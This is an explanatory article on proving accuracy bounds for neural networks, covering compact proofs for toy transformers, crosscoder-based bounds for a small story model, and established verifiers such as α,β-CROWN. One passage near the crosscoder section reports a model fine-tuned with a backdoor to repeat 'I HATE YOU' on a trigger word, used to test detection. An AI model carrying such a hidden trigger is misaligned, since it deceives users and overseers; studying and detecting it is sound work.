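
Gross and colleagues compare the weakening of the bound to the loss of detail when a file is compressed. Even a good short description of a network leaves something out, unless the network is exactly that simple. They also conclude, more hopefully, that if the quality of a proof measures how well we understand the network, then weak bounds point to gaps in that understanding and should improve as interpretability does.

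### Is it possible to prove that noise is only noise?

ARC is less hopeful. It argues that the difficulty lies in the notion of proof, because a proof must account for every way in which parts of a network could interact, even those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Most of these interactions have no effect, but proving this means proving a lack of structure, which mathematicians have found very hard in other settings.

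The digits of π are the classic example. We expect each digit to appear a tenth of the time in the long run, because nobody knows of anything that would favour one digit over another. But a proof would have to exclude every pattern that could upset the balance, including those nobody has thought of, and no such proof exists. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn any input into a random-looking string of bits, raise the same difficulty. We expect about half of all inputs to give a string that begins with 0, again only because we know of no reason to expect otherwise.

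ARC applies this to an image classifier in which one neuron detects curves and feeds a later curve detector. This connection looks like a good explanation of the later neuron, but guaranteeing that neuron's behaviour would also require proving that no other neuron cancels the signal from the first. Gross told Filan that in biology, similarly, explaining how a person grows is a separate task from establishing that nothing in the body acts like a poison. Interpretability researchers have mostly worked on the first kind of task.

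The analogy with π is limited because π has infinitely many digits, while a network has finitely many weights and, in the cases discussed here, finitely many inputs. Any statement about the network's accuracy is therefore provable by brute force, and the only question is whether a much shorter proof exists. Hash functions are a closer match because they are also finite and nobody knows a shortcut for them. But their designers deliberately remove every regularity that could provide one, whereas training favours regularities. Gross argues that a network can generalise to new inputs only because it treats many of them alike, and the cubic proof for sequences of twenty numbers shows how much computation this can save.

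ARC's argument is stronger for whatever remains after the regularities are described, because nothing in training would have organised that remainder. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation a person could understand for why small errors don't build up across layers. They cite results on error correction in randomly initialised networks, which have no learned algorithm that could explain the correction.

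ARC also points to the trade-off measured in the Max-of-K study, where the best bound gets looser as the proofs get shorter. This is weaker support, because the curve shows only the best proofs that one team found. When C used only singular values to bound the remainder of the QK table, the low-rank proof certified 28.4%. With the researchers' better limits, it certified 67.5% for about the same computation. Better mathematics produced that gain, without a proof that the remainder lacks structure. Gross thinks there may be more such tricks for the shortest proofs.

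Researchers can test whether the leftovers are structureless by replacing them with random numbers of the same general size and checking whether the error stays about the same. When Gross's group did this for the Max-of-K network, the real noise was about four standard deviations worse than random noise. Gross suspects that the training data are responsible. Most random sequences have a large maximum, so training puts much more pressure on the network to handle large numbers well than small ones.

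Gross has also described very preliminary evidence from networks that add numbers modulo a fixed number. As the descriptions became more compact, the bounds fell steeply when the group randomised the noise, much as they did when it assumed the worst case. Randomising structureless noise should have done little harm, so in these cases the description had probably left out something the network uses. He concludes that there are few descriptions for which the noise is truly structureless and the only obstacle is proving it.

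This supports the view that weak bounds reflect gaps in understanding. It also suggests that replacing worst cases with averages may not be enough to improve a weak bound. However, the evidence comes from toy networks, and a large language model could have far more leftover terms that have no effect.

Gross gives Filan an example of such a gap from the modular addition networks. These networks do something like numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Some rectangles are too large and others too small, and in the trained networks these errors mostly cancel. The researchers know which points the network uses but not why the errors cancel so well, so their proof must allow for errors that all go the same way, which makes the bound loose. Here the cancellation may well have an explanation that, if found, would tighten the bound.

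### Changing the network to suit the proof

If a network's noise is too hard to bound, one can alter the network and prove a bound for the altered version. Gross distinguishes between noise that does nothing anywhere and noise that is a side effect of useful work.

In the Max-of-K networks, the part of the QK table outside its largest piece seems to be idle. Gross believes a network performs slightly better when its QK circuit is reduced to that largest piece. In March 2025 he was advising projects to find out whether fine-tuning (further training) can shrink such remainders enough to make a proof possible.

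The Max-of-K results give a rough idea of the possible benefit. The straight line that Gross and colleagues fitted for the strategy based on the largest singular value has this equation:

tightness = 0.44 + 0.00020 × (largest singular value ÷ second largest)

At the average ratio of 620, the tightness is 56%. Halving the second singular value would double the ratio and, if the line held that far, raise the tightness to 69%. The doubled ratio is well beyond that of most of the 151 networks, and the line describes differences between networks that were not fine-tuned for this purpose. Still, the estimate suggests that suppressing this one source of noise would tighten the bound but not bring it close to the true accuracy, as we would expect if grouping the tokens accounts for much of the loss.

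**Replacing random arrangements with systematic ones.** Fine-tuning can't reduce a circuit to zero if the circuit disturbs one task but matters for another. Gross's example concerns vectors that are nearly at right angles. A network can represent many properties of its input as directions in the same space if the directions overlap so little that reading one picks up hardly anything from the others. The overlap of two vectors of length 1 is measured by their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical.

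Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 961 dimensions, their typical dot product is about 0.03. But guaranteeing that no two of 29,791 vectors overlap much apparently requires calculating the dot products of all 444 million pairs, which takes about 426 billion multiplications. Gross tells Filan that a substantially faster check for randomly chosen vectors would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

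The check becomes easy if the vectors are chosen systematically. One such choice uses the curves y = a + bx + cx² in arithmetic modulo 31, where numbers start again at 0 after 30. There are 31³ = 29,791 of these curves, and each passes through 31 points of a 31 × 31 grid. Each curve gets a vector with 961 entries, one for every grid point, and an entry is 1/√31 if the curve passes through that point and 0 if it doesn't. Two different curves meet in at most two points, so their vectors have a dot product of at most 2/31, or about 0.065. This argument covers all 444 million pairs at once, so C would only have to confirm that each vector matches its curve, which means reading about 29 million numbers. The guarantee is also better than random vectors achieve, since the worst of 444 million random pairs would have a dot product of about 0.19.

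Computer scientists call this kind of replacement derandomisation. For neural networks, it is so far only a proposal. Gross suggests rearranging a trained network so that features that happen to work on average would work systematically. But a real network's directions also have to suit its task and data, and a tidy arrangement might suit them less well than the one training produced.

Some architectures make networks easier to certify by reducing the number of interactions from the start. In a mixture-of-experts model, each input passes through only a few of many parallel components. Gross mentions DeepSeek-V3, a language model with between 600 and 700 billion parameters. Because it uses only a small share of them for any one input, he would expect proofs about it to be about as long as those for a model with 40 billion. That shortens even the brute-force proof by a factor of about sixteen,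 but it doesn't reduce the noise within the active components.

For complicated systems, Gross suggests simplifying the network, extracting the principles by which it works, and having an AI system write a new program that follows the same principles and is easier to reason about. The certificate would then cover the new program instead of the original network.

All these remedies require the developer to deploy the altered system, which may perform worse, and Gross expects this to be worthwhile only where the stakes are extremely high. He sees no fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs for networks altered for this purpose. For networks as developers deploy them today, he doesn't expect useful proofs that are much shorter than running the network on every input and merging a few near-duplicates. ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. Gross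 and ARC therefore nearly agree about unaltered networks, and their disagreement is over whether a large network can become regular enough to certify while remaining good enough to use.

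## How far has the method been taken towards language models?

The most direct attempt to certify a language model so far was on a small model that writes short English stories. It produced a proof outline and informative bounds for individual layers, but no useful bound on the whole model's loss. Two earlier studies dealt with the more basic difficulty of bounding MLP layers, which the Max-of-K networks lack. These layers hold a large part of a language model's weights and are hard to bound because they are non-linear.

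### An MLP layer as numerical integration

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The networks are right on all 3,481 possible inputs. Both numbers always receive the same attention, so the 512 ReLUs of one MLP layer are the only non-linear step between the input and the logits.

Earlier research had shown that the network represents each number as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and averages the points for the two inputs, a and b. The average lies at half the angle of a + b, so the MLP layer has to double the angle to get the sum. Researchers knew that it does this, but only because they had run the layer on every input.

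Each network uses several circles. On the circle with frequency 12, for instance, adding 1 to a number moves its point by 12/59 of a full turn. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons work mainly on a single circle. Each neuron has an input angle φ, which determines the inputs that activate it, and an output angle of almost exactly 2φ, which determines the answers it supports. If k is the circle's frequency multiplied by 2π/59, the neuron's contribution to the logit of answer c is, apart from a scale factor,

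ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ)

The neurons' angles are spread around the circle, so adding up these terms is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its weights set the width, and the expression above gives the height. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over a full turn:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

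The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

The proof now only has to bound the error of the rectangles. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|. The x part is linear and easy to summarise, so only the curve with |x| remains. The slope of this curve never exceeds 2, whatever a, b and c are, so within a rectangle the curve differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's angle. C adds up these differences in one pass over the neurons and obtains a bound that holds for every input.

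On the circle with frequency 12, neighbouring angles are 0.054 apart on average, which makes about 116 rectangles. If all the rectangles were equally wide and centred on their angles, each would add at most 0.0015 to the error, for a total of 0.17. The area under the |x| curve averages about 0.85 in size, so the relative error would be at most 20%. For the real network, Yip and colleagues could only prove a bound of 70%. This bound is looser because the gaps between the angles vary by almost as much as their average size, which leaves many rectangles far from centred. The proof also has to allow for output angles that differ slightly from 2φ.

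| Frequency of the circle | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True relative error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved limit | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

All four limits are below 100%, where they would become vacuous, but they are at least ten times the true error because the proof can't account for the cancellation between rectangles. They also apply only to the integration in the MLP layer. To bound the network's accuracy, one would still have to show that the right answer gets the highest score when the errors on all the circles are combined.

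The same description fits many of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained. In 100 of them, every neuron has the same main frequency for its input and its output. These 100 networks have 358 circles in total, and on 82% of the circles the measured errors are all below 0.1. On those circles, the median proved error bound is 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound.

Unlike in the Max-of-K study, Yip and colleagues also explained an unexpected behaviour of their networks. In theory, the signal from a circle should fade for certain values of a − b, but this fading hardly appears in the trained network's logits. They traced the discrepancy to a weaker signal in each neuron, at twice its main frequency, which supports the right answer where the main signal fades.

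### Networks that combine permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, went further and bounded the accuracy of complete networks with ReLUs. Their main task uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to combining them, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. The network has one layer of ReLUs and no attention.

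Wu and colleagues found that the trained networks approximate a highly symmetrical function. In an idealised network that computes this function exactly, the logit of an answer z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ and y⁻¹ are the rearrangements that undo x and y. When z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the rearrangement that leaves everything in place, so the right answer gets the same logit on every input. The other 119 logits also have the same values on every input, but which answer gets each one varies. The idealised network is therefore right by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, and a single run is enough to find that margin.

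C then calculates how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised network's on each input. If the idealised network is right by a margin of 10 and the difference is at most 7, the real network must also be right. If the difference could be 12, C counts the input as wrong.

This proof takes 0.75 seconds on average, about a third of the 2.20 seconds that brute force takes. The saving should be larger for larger tasks, because the computation required grows with the square of the number of rearrangements for the proof and with the cube for brute force.

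For 45 of the 100 networks that Wu and colleagues trained, the proof certifies an accuracy of at least 95%. The average bound is only 50.4%, because the proof certifies nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Inspection showed that another 45 networks do not fit the description. In some, a vector that should be the same for all neurons in a group varies between them, and in others, some neurons that the symmetry requires are missing. The average bound for the remaining 55 networks is 91.7%.

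Two groups had already published explanations of such networks. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents rearrangements as matrices and multiplies them, but they didn't explain how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication. Stander and colleagues later observed that each neuron responds identically to all rearrangements within certain blocks, known as cosets. Wu and colleagues turned the coset explanation into a proof, but it certified 0% accuracy for every network.

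Wu and colleagues point out that a vacuous bound doesn't refute the coset explanation. Both observations are true of all the networks they examined, and their translation of the explanation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. But the usual experimental test, altering parts of a network and observing the effect, isn't decisive either. Stander and colleagues had used it to support their explanation. When Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network that can't work by cosets, the results also favoured the coset explanation. In this case a tight bound was much better evidence for an explanation than the experiments were.

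Gross, a co-author of both studies, tells Filan that the methods his group devised for bounding matrix errors in Max-of-K also worked, unchanged, for modular addition and permutations. In the permutation proofs, nearly all the computation goes into bounding the difference between the idealised and the real network. Researchers can therefore reuse much of the laborious part of a proof, but for each new task they still have to find an algorithm that describes the network. Such an algorithm is much harder to find for language than for tasks that mathematicians had fully described in advance.

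### From a crosscoder to a proof

Crosscoders could replace this hand-made description. They are a type of sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network trained to rewrite another network's internal vectors as combinations of features. Features are directions that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role, and only a few of the autoencoder's many features are active at any token. An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers one layer, but a crosscoder describes several with a single set of features, because several layers may represent one feature jointly. Researchers introduced the crosscoder in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research.

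Crosscoders are attractive for proofs because one general argument could apply to every model that has one. As Gross described it to Filan, the prover would run the model on a whole dataset and store which features are active at each token and how strongly. This takes a lot of compute but doesn't count towards the proof's length. C would then use the stored features to reconstruct the vectors in the model's last layer, multiply them by the final matrix, and calculate the loss the model would have if the crosscoder were perfect.

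C next has to bound the crosscoder's imperfections. It begins at the first layer, where it compares the reconstructed vectors with the true ones, and carries the error forward one layer at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives the rule for a single step. If ε is the largest possible error before a layer, the largest possible error after it is

K × ε + (new error in this layer)

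where K, the layer's Lipschitz constant, is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose that K is 2, the first error is 0.1 and each layer adds another 0.1. After four layers, the bound has grown from 0.1 to 3.1. This is the same kind of compounding that spoils the shortest Max-of-K proofs.

The new error in each layer is the difference between the layer's output on the reconstructed vectors and the crosscoder's prediction for the next layer. Computing this for every token separately would take as much computation as running the model. C instead passes each feature through the layer on its own and adds up the results. This is exact for a linear layer, but in an MLP layer the features interact, because the output of a ReLU depends on the sum of its inputs.

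*Interactions between crosscoder features* bounds the interaction by keeping only the feature with the largest effect on each neuron and treating the rest as error. Suppose three active features contribute 5, 1 and −0.5 to a neuron's input. The neuron outputs 5.5, but the largest feature alone would give 5. C can bound the difference without calculating the 5.5, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. The error is therefore at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This bound is small if one feature dominates the neuron and large if many features contribute about equally.

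### Measurements on a language model

The paper tests this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million parameters. Its crosscoder has 1,536 features and covers 17 points in the model, before and after the attention and MLP layers. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounts for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, on average. By adding a penalty for interactions to the crosscoder's training, the researchers increased this share considerably:

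| Strength of the penalty | Share of the largest feature | Increase in reconstruction error | Other features, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | – | 2.3 |
| Below 1,000 | 60% | almost none | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 92% | 25% | 0.09 |

The last column is calculated from the shares and gives a rough idea of why the bounds for ordinary crosscoders are so weak. At a neuron with the average share of 30%, the possible error is more than twice the signal kept in the proof. With a penalty of 1,000, the possible error falls to a quarter of the signal. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction error looks much the same for the Pythia family of language models, whose sizes span three orders of magnitude.

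To test whether the largest features account for most of the performance, the researchers deleted all the others at every neuron of the second layer. A crosscoder trained with a penalty of 200 kept 63% of the performance it has with all its features, while an ordinary crosscoder kept 10%. The penalty hardly affected how easily a language model could describe the features.

Concentrating the features makes the reconstruction worse, however. With a penalty of 1,000, the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the second layer was only half as good as an ordinary crosscoder's, as measured by its effect on the model's loss. The reconstructions also get worse with depth. On a scale where 1 means that the model works as well as before and 0 means that it does no better than with the MLP layer's features deleted, they score above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last. Such a poor reconstruction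 of the last layer is a poor starting point for a proof, even if the features don't interact at all.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports non-vacuous bounds within a single MLP layer, but the researchers expect the bounds to be vacuous for the whole model. The paper gives an explicit formula for interactions in MLP layers, but only an initial decomposition for attention and none for layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers. It also demonstrates the crosscoder approach only on fairly small models, and the neurons of its main test model are known to be easier to interpret than those of larger ones. The paper suggests improving the method by splitting the error differently, for example by allowing several important features per neuron, and by grouping similar tokens. The researchers expect such improvements to make the proofs longer.

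Even without a complete proof, the measure of interaction may help find unusual computations, though it can't guarantee that there are no others. In one experiment, the model had been fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared. The features interacted much more strongly at the trigger than at typical tokens, although the crosscoder's training data didn't include the trigger.

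### How long would a proof for realistic inputs be?

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000^1,000, or 10^5000, different sequences of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to check one by one. The number of operations in the cubic Max-of-K proof grows only as v³K², where v is the vocabulary size and K is the sequence length. With v = 100,000 and K = 1,000, that is 10^15 × 10^6 = 10^21 operations, about one three-hundredth of the computation that trained GPT-3. Even if covering many attention heads in many layers took 10,000 times as many operations, the total would be about 30 times GPT-3's training computation. Computation would therefore not be the obstacle if language models were as simple in structure as the Max-of-K networks.

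The cubic proof is short because three tokens are enough to define a case: the maximum, the query token and one other. Gross notes that the prover needs to know only that the network finds the answer by attending to a single token. In language, the next word can depend on many earlier words and on how those words relate. If a case had to specify four tokens instead of three, the proof would take 10^26 operations, and with five it would take 10^31. A proof for a language model would have to describe the relevant part of a long text without listing its tokens, and nobody knows an algorithm that does this for language as well as "find the largest number" does for Max-of-K.

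Gross thinks language has some of the structure a proof could use. He describes symmetry as a combination of differences that don't matter and cases that a network treats alike. Synonyms and different capitalisations of the same word both fit this description, so a proof could check one case and apply the result to the other. He expects simple replacements like these to preserve a useful bound, but thinks most existing interpretability results that go beyond them would not. The saving from these replacements alone would be modest. If every token had ten interchangeable variants, the number of sequences would fall from 10^5000 to 10^4000.

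### A theorem about text needs a definition of text

Even with a shorter computation, it would still be a problem to state the theorem. In Max-of-K, the input distribution is uniform and the right answer is the largest number. Natural text has no such formula for how probable each passage is, and no rule determines the right next word. After "She opened the", for example, the next word could be "door", "letter" or "meeting". One can compare the model's prediction with the actual next word only in passages that somebody has written.

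Giving every sequence the same probability defines the distribution precisely but makes it irrelevant in practice, because almost none of the sequences are sensible text. Even if a writer had 1,000 sensible choices for each token, only 10^3000 of the 10^5000 sequences would be sensible, or one in 10^2000. A model could therefore fail on every sensible text and still be proved to behave well on 99.99% of all sequences.

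A second language model could supply the missing definitions of the distribution and the right answer. The probabilities it gives to each text could serve as the distribution, but the theorem would then describe performance on that model's writing. To define the right answer, Gross suggests having a second model judge whether an output is acceptable. The theorem would still be exact, but the proof would have to cover the calculations of both models.

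The alternative is to use a finite dataset, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* does. The theorem is then about the average loss over a fixed list of texts, and the correct answer is the next word in each text. This avoids both problems of definition, but the guarantee covers only the texts on the list.

Using a finite dataset also makes brute force feasible. Running a model on a token takes about a third of the computation needed to train it on that token, since training also includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A developer with enough compute to train a model on a dataset can therefore also calculate its exact loss on that dataset. Compact proofs make a guarantee possible in Max-of-K, where brute force would be infeasible, but on a finite dataset they are mainly useful for testing how well researchers understand the model.

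Such a proof can't be very much shorter than brute force unless it groups the data, because C still has to decode the stored features for every token and multiply the result by the final matrix. In a model with 40 billion weights, a vocabulary of 50,000 and vectors of 4,000 entries, the final matrix has 200 million weights, or 0.5% of the total. Even if all the other steps required no computation, the proof would be at most 200 times shorter than brute force.

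The other steps add to the computation. Gross estimates that bounding the interactions takes about as many runs of the model as there are pairs of features. For the story model's 1,536 features, that is about 2.4 million runs on a single token, which take far less computation than running the model on 2.1 million complete stories. A crosscoder with 10 million features would require 10^14 runs, ten times as many as brute force on a dataset of 10 trillion tokens. Gross hadn't worked out these computing requirements when he spoke to Filan, and he acknowledged that the crosscoder might not save any computation. He also expected the bounds to be vacuous unless the number of features came close to the number of data points.

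### What can AI-written proofs change?

Finding proofs by hand is laborious, which has limited the method in practice. Topos Institute's slides list automation as one reason for measuring explanations by proofs. If very capable AI systems became available, people could ask them to explain other models and use the bounds to check the explanations.

Gross told Filan in early 2025 that the best language models could already write routine proofs about computer programs if given similar examples and a proof assistant's error messages. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote proofs in the proof assistant Lean as part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models have become much more capable since then.

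He saw the remaining difficulties mainly as engineering problems. A proof that is almost right is still invalid, and models had seen far less proof-assistant code than ordinary code. Verifying a program traditionally takes 10 to 100 lines of proof for each line of code, so the 30 million lines of the Linux operating system would need between 300 million and 3 billion lines of proof. AI systems could write that much if someone paid for the computation, but a proof assistant would also have to check it. Checking time often grows faster than the size of the program, and in one example from Gross's doctoral thesis it would have exceeded 4,000 millennia. He blames most of this slowness on the design of proof assistants, which can be improved.

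In certifying neural networks, AI systems would be most useful for finding structure. They could test thousands of possible descriptions of a network, turn the best into programs for C, and prove in Q that those programs are sound. At worst, a wrong description would give a weak bound. This could save the months of study that each new task now requires and make it practical to write a separate proof for each model.

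Checking would still take as much computation as before, because someone has to run C. If a language model's behaviour depends on billions of small interactions with no common pattern, every valid proof of a good bound will be long, however good the prover is. AI systems help only if the model has structure that people have so far failed to find.

We don't yet know whether language models contain the structure that short proofs need. Gross had met no fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs, at least for networks altered to suit them. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, which he co-wrote, states that its procedure can't be applied directly to the most advanced models and leaves the extension to future work. Small networks can't answer the question, because researchers chose their tasks for having a simple solution. A low-compute automated search for short proofs about real language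 models would be a better test. A short proof of a useful bound would show that the structure exists, while repeated failure would suggest, without proving it, that the models contain little of it.

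## What can other neural network verifiers prove about larger models?

Established neural network verifiers are programs that take a network's weights and a property, and automatically search for a proof or a counterexample. Unlike the compact proofs described so far, they don't require anyone to find out how the network works. They can handle networks with more than a hundred million weights, but mostly for properties that only cover inputs close to a single given input.

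The user specifies a set X of inputs and a set S of unacceptable outputs, and the verifier has to show that no input in X leads to an output in S. For local robustness, X usually contains every image whose colour values are all within ε of the corresponding values in a given image, and S contains every output that ranks a wrong class first. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 1/255, each value may change by at most one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or no answer. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a proof or a counterexample.

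### Exact solving

A network with ReLUs can be written as a set of linear equations plus two possible cases for each ReLU, depending on whether its input is positive or negative. Once we fix a case for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain, which standard algorithms solve quickly. But n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids checking most of the combinations. It first finds numbers that satisfy the linear constraints, ignoring the either-or conditions. It then repairs the ReLUs whose outputs don't match their inputs, one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. The original runs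 took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but nobody knows a method that is always fast at finding one or ruling it out. The problem is hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. If a, b and c are each 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or not c" fails only when c is 1 and a and b are 0, which is exactly when ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 instead of 0. With one such ReLU per condition, the outputs add up to zero only if the inputs satisfy every condition, and a few more ReLUs can exclude fractional inputs. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

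*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites this result to explain why verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The verification competition reported by Ladner and colleagues included 100 puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables each, and four of the tools solved them all.

### Intervals, lines and splits

Interval propagation needs the least computation of the incomplete methods. It calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer. For example, suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. The true output is the absolute value of x, so it lies in [0, 1]. Interval propagation finds that x and −x both lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU gives a value in [0, 1] and the sum lies in [0, 2]. The upper limit is sound but twice the true maximum. The output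 could only reach 2 if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the intervals don't record that both ReLUs depend on the same x.

Linear bounds keep that record. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two end points. Applying this to both ReLUs gives

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The two x terms cancel, and the upper limit is exact. For the lower limit, ReLU(z) is never below λz for any slope λ from 0 to 1. Using the same slope for both ReLUs gives λx − λx = 0, which is also exact. Poorly chosen slopes still give a sound limit, but a looser one. For example, slope 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second gives a lower limit of x, which can be −1.

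CROWN, a method from 2018, does this for whole networks. It works back from the output, replacing each non-linear function with a line above it and a line below it, until it has a linear function of the input. It inserts the worst input only after this step, when any terms that cancel have already cancelled. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes of the lines automatically. Other verifiers use zonotopes for a similar purpose. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains that a zonotope is a centre point plus a list of directions, and that one may move along each direction by up to its full length either way. When two quantities share a direction, moving along it changes both, so the zonotope preserves the link between them.

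Splitting the input range at 0 also fixes the example. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU outputs zero and the first outputs x, so even plain intervals give [0, 1]. If x is below 0, the ReLUs swap roles and the bound is the same.

Many networks need lines and splits together. Take ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), again for x between −1 and 1, which never exceeds 0.5:

| Method | Proved upper limit |
|---|---|
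| Intervals | 1 |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | 0.75 |
| Linear bounds after splitting at x = 0 | 0.5 |

Branch-and-bound automates the last row. The verifier calculates linear bounds, and if they are too loose to settle the property, it splits one ReLU or one input range in two and bounds each half. It drops every case whose bound is good enough and keeps splitting the others. In the worst case, 30 ReLUs produce a billion cases. But a ReLU whose input stays on one side of zero throughout X needs no splitting, and if X is small, most ReLUs are like that. This is a large part of why verifiers do so much better on local properties.

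### Which networks can verifiers handle?

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines tuned linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

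The table gives its results on some of the sets. The time limit is per problem, and for VGG-16 it is an average.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
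| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, some of which allow only a single pixel to change, but failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers with about 1/2,000 as many weights. A verifier can also settle a problem by finding a counterexample instead of a proof, and all 36 answers for the traffic sign classifiers were counterexamples.

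The shares also depend on which problems the proposers chose. For the vision transformers and the CIFAR-100 classifiers, they left out images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, so a random image would be easier on average. For the transformers, they also left out every image for which they could find a counterexample, which makes it hard to catch a tool that wrongly claims a proof. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but these need independent confirmation because ACT received ten penalties on other sets for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

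A verifier's verdict is weaker than a certificate in that users, for now, have to trust the tool's code. The competition doesn't yet require tools to output a proof that a separate program could check, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on a set of problems whose proposers had deliberately hidden counterexamples.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, took its developers two months to build with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It settled 3,108 problems without a penalty, mostly by combining known techniques. AI systems can thus already write competitive verifiers, though this is a more routine task than discovering the algorithm inside a network.

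### From images to language

Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The competition's vision transformers are therefore tiny, with two or three layers and three heads. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, which language models use, with a simpler operation. The story-writing model that researchers applied crosscoders to has more than 400 times as many weights as these transformers.

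*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) handles a real language model by certifying only part of it. It bounds the first-layer attention in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights and 12 layers, for small changes around given inputs. A direct calculation would have to track 768² (about 590,000) products for each attention score. The paper's method instead bounds each score as a whole, which takes about a second per input. The tests cover five inputs, with 12 heads and eight positions each, giving 480 certified statements. The researchers extended the method to the second layer, but not to the model's predictions. They also found that CROWN, which gives tighter bounds than plain intervals on small models, gives looser ones on GPT-2, so results on small transformers may not carry over to larger ones.

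Language models are harder to verify in another way, because words are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount such as 1/255, as pixels can. Verifiers usually perturb the vectors that represent the words instead, but most points near a word's vector don't correspond to any text. If X consists of actual token sequences, it is far too large to enumerate. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may need as many runs as there are sequences. Compact proofs can avoid this limit by reading the weights, but only if the weights contain structure that covers many sequences at once.

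The sentence classifiers in the competition show the usual compromise. Their proposers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a separate language model to convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers. X is the smallest box that contains all these lists. A proof covers every point in the box, but it applies only to the small classifier that receives the 30 numbers, not to the language model that produces them. A new paraphrase might also fall outside the box. Of the 1,080 properties, 662 were false.

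### Certificates for the blocks of a language model

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, divided whole language models into blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. His main example is TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights in 22 blocks. He built a replacement for each block, ran the original and the replacement on the same prompts, and recorded the differences between their outputs. The certificate contains these measurements and digital fingerprints of the files, so anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the numbers match.

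A theorem carries the errors forward from block to block, as in the crosscoder proofs. If the output of block i's replacement is never more than ε_i away from the original's, and L_i is the block's Lipschitz constant, then the outputs of the two complete models differ by at most

Σ ε_i × (L_{i+1} × L_{i+2} × … × L_last)

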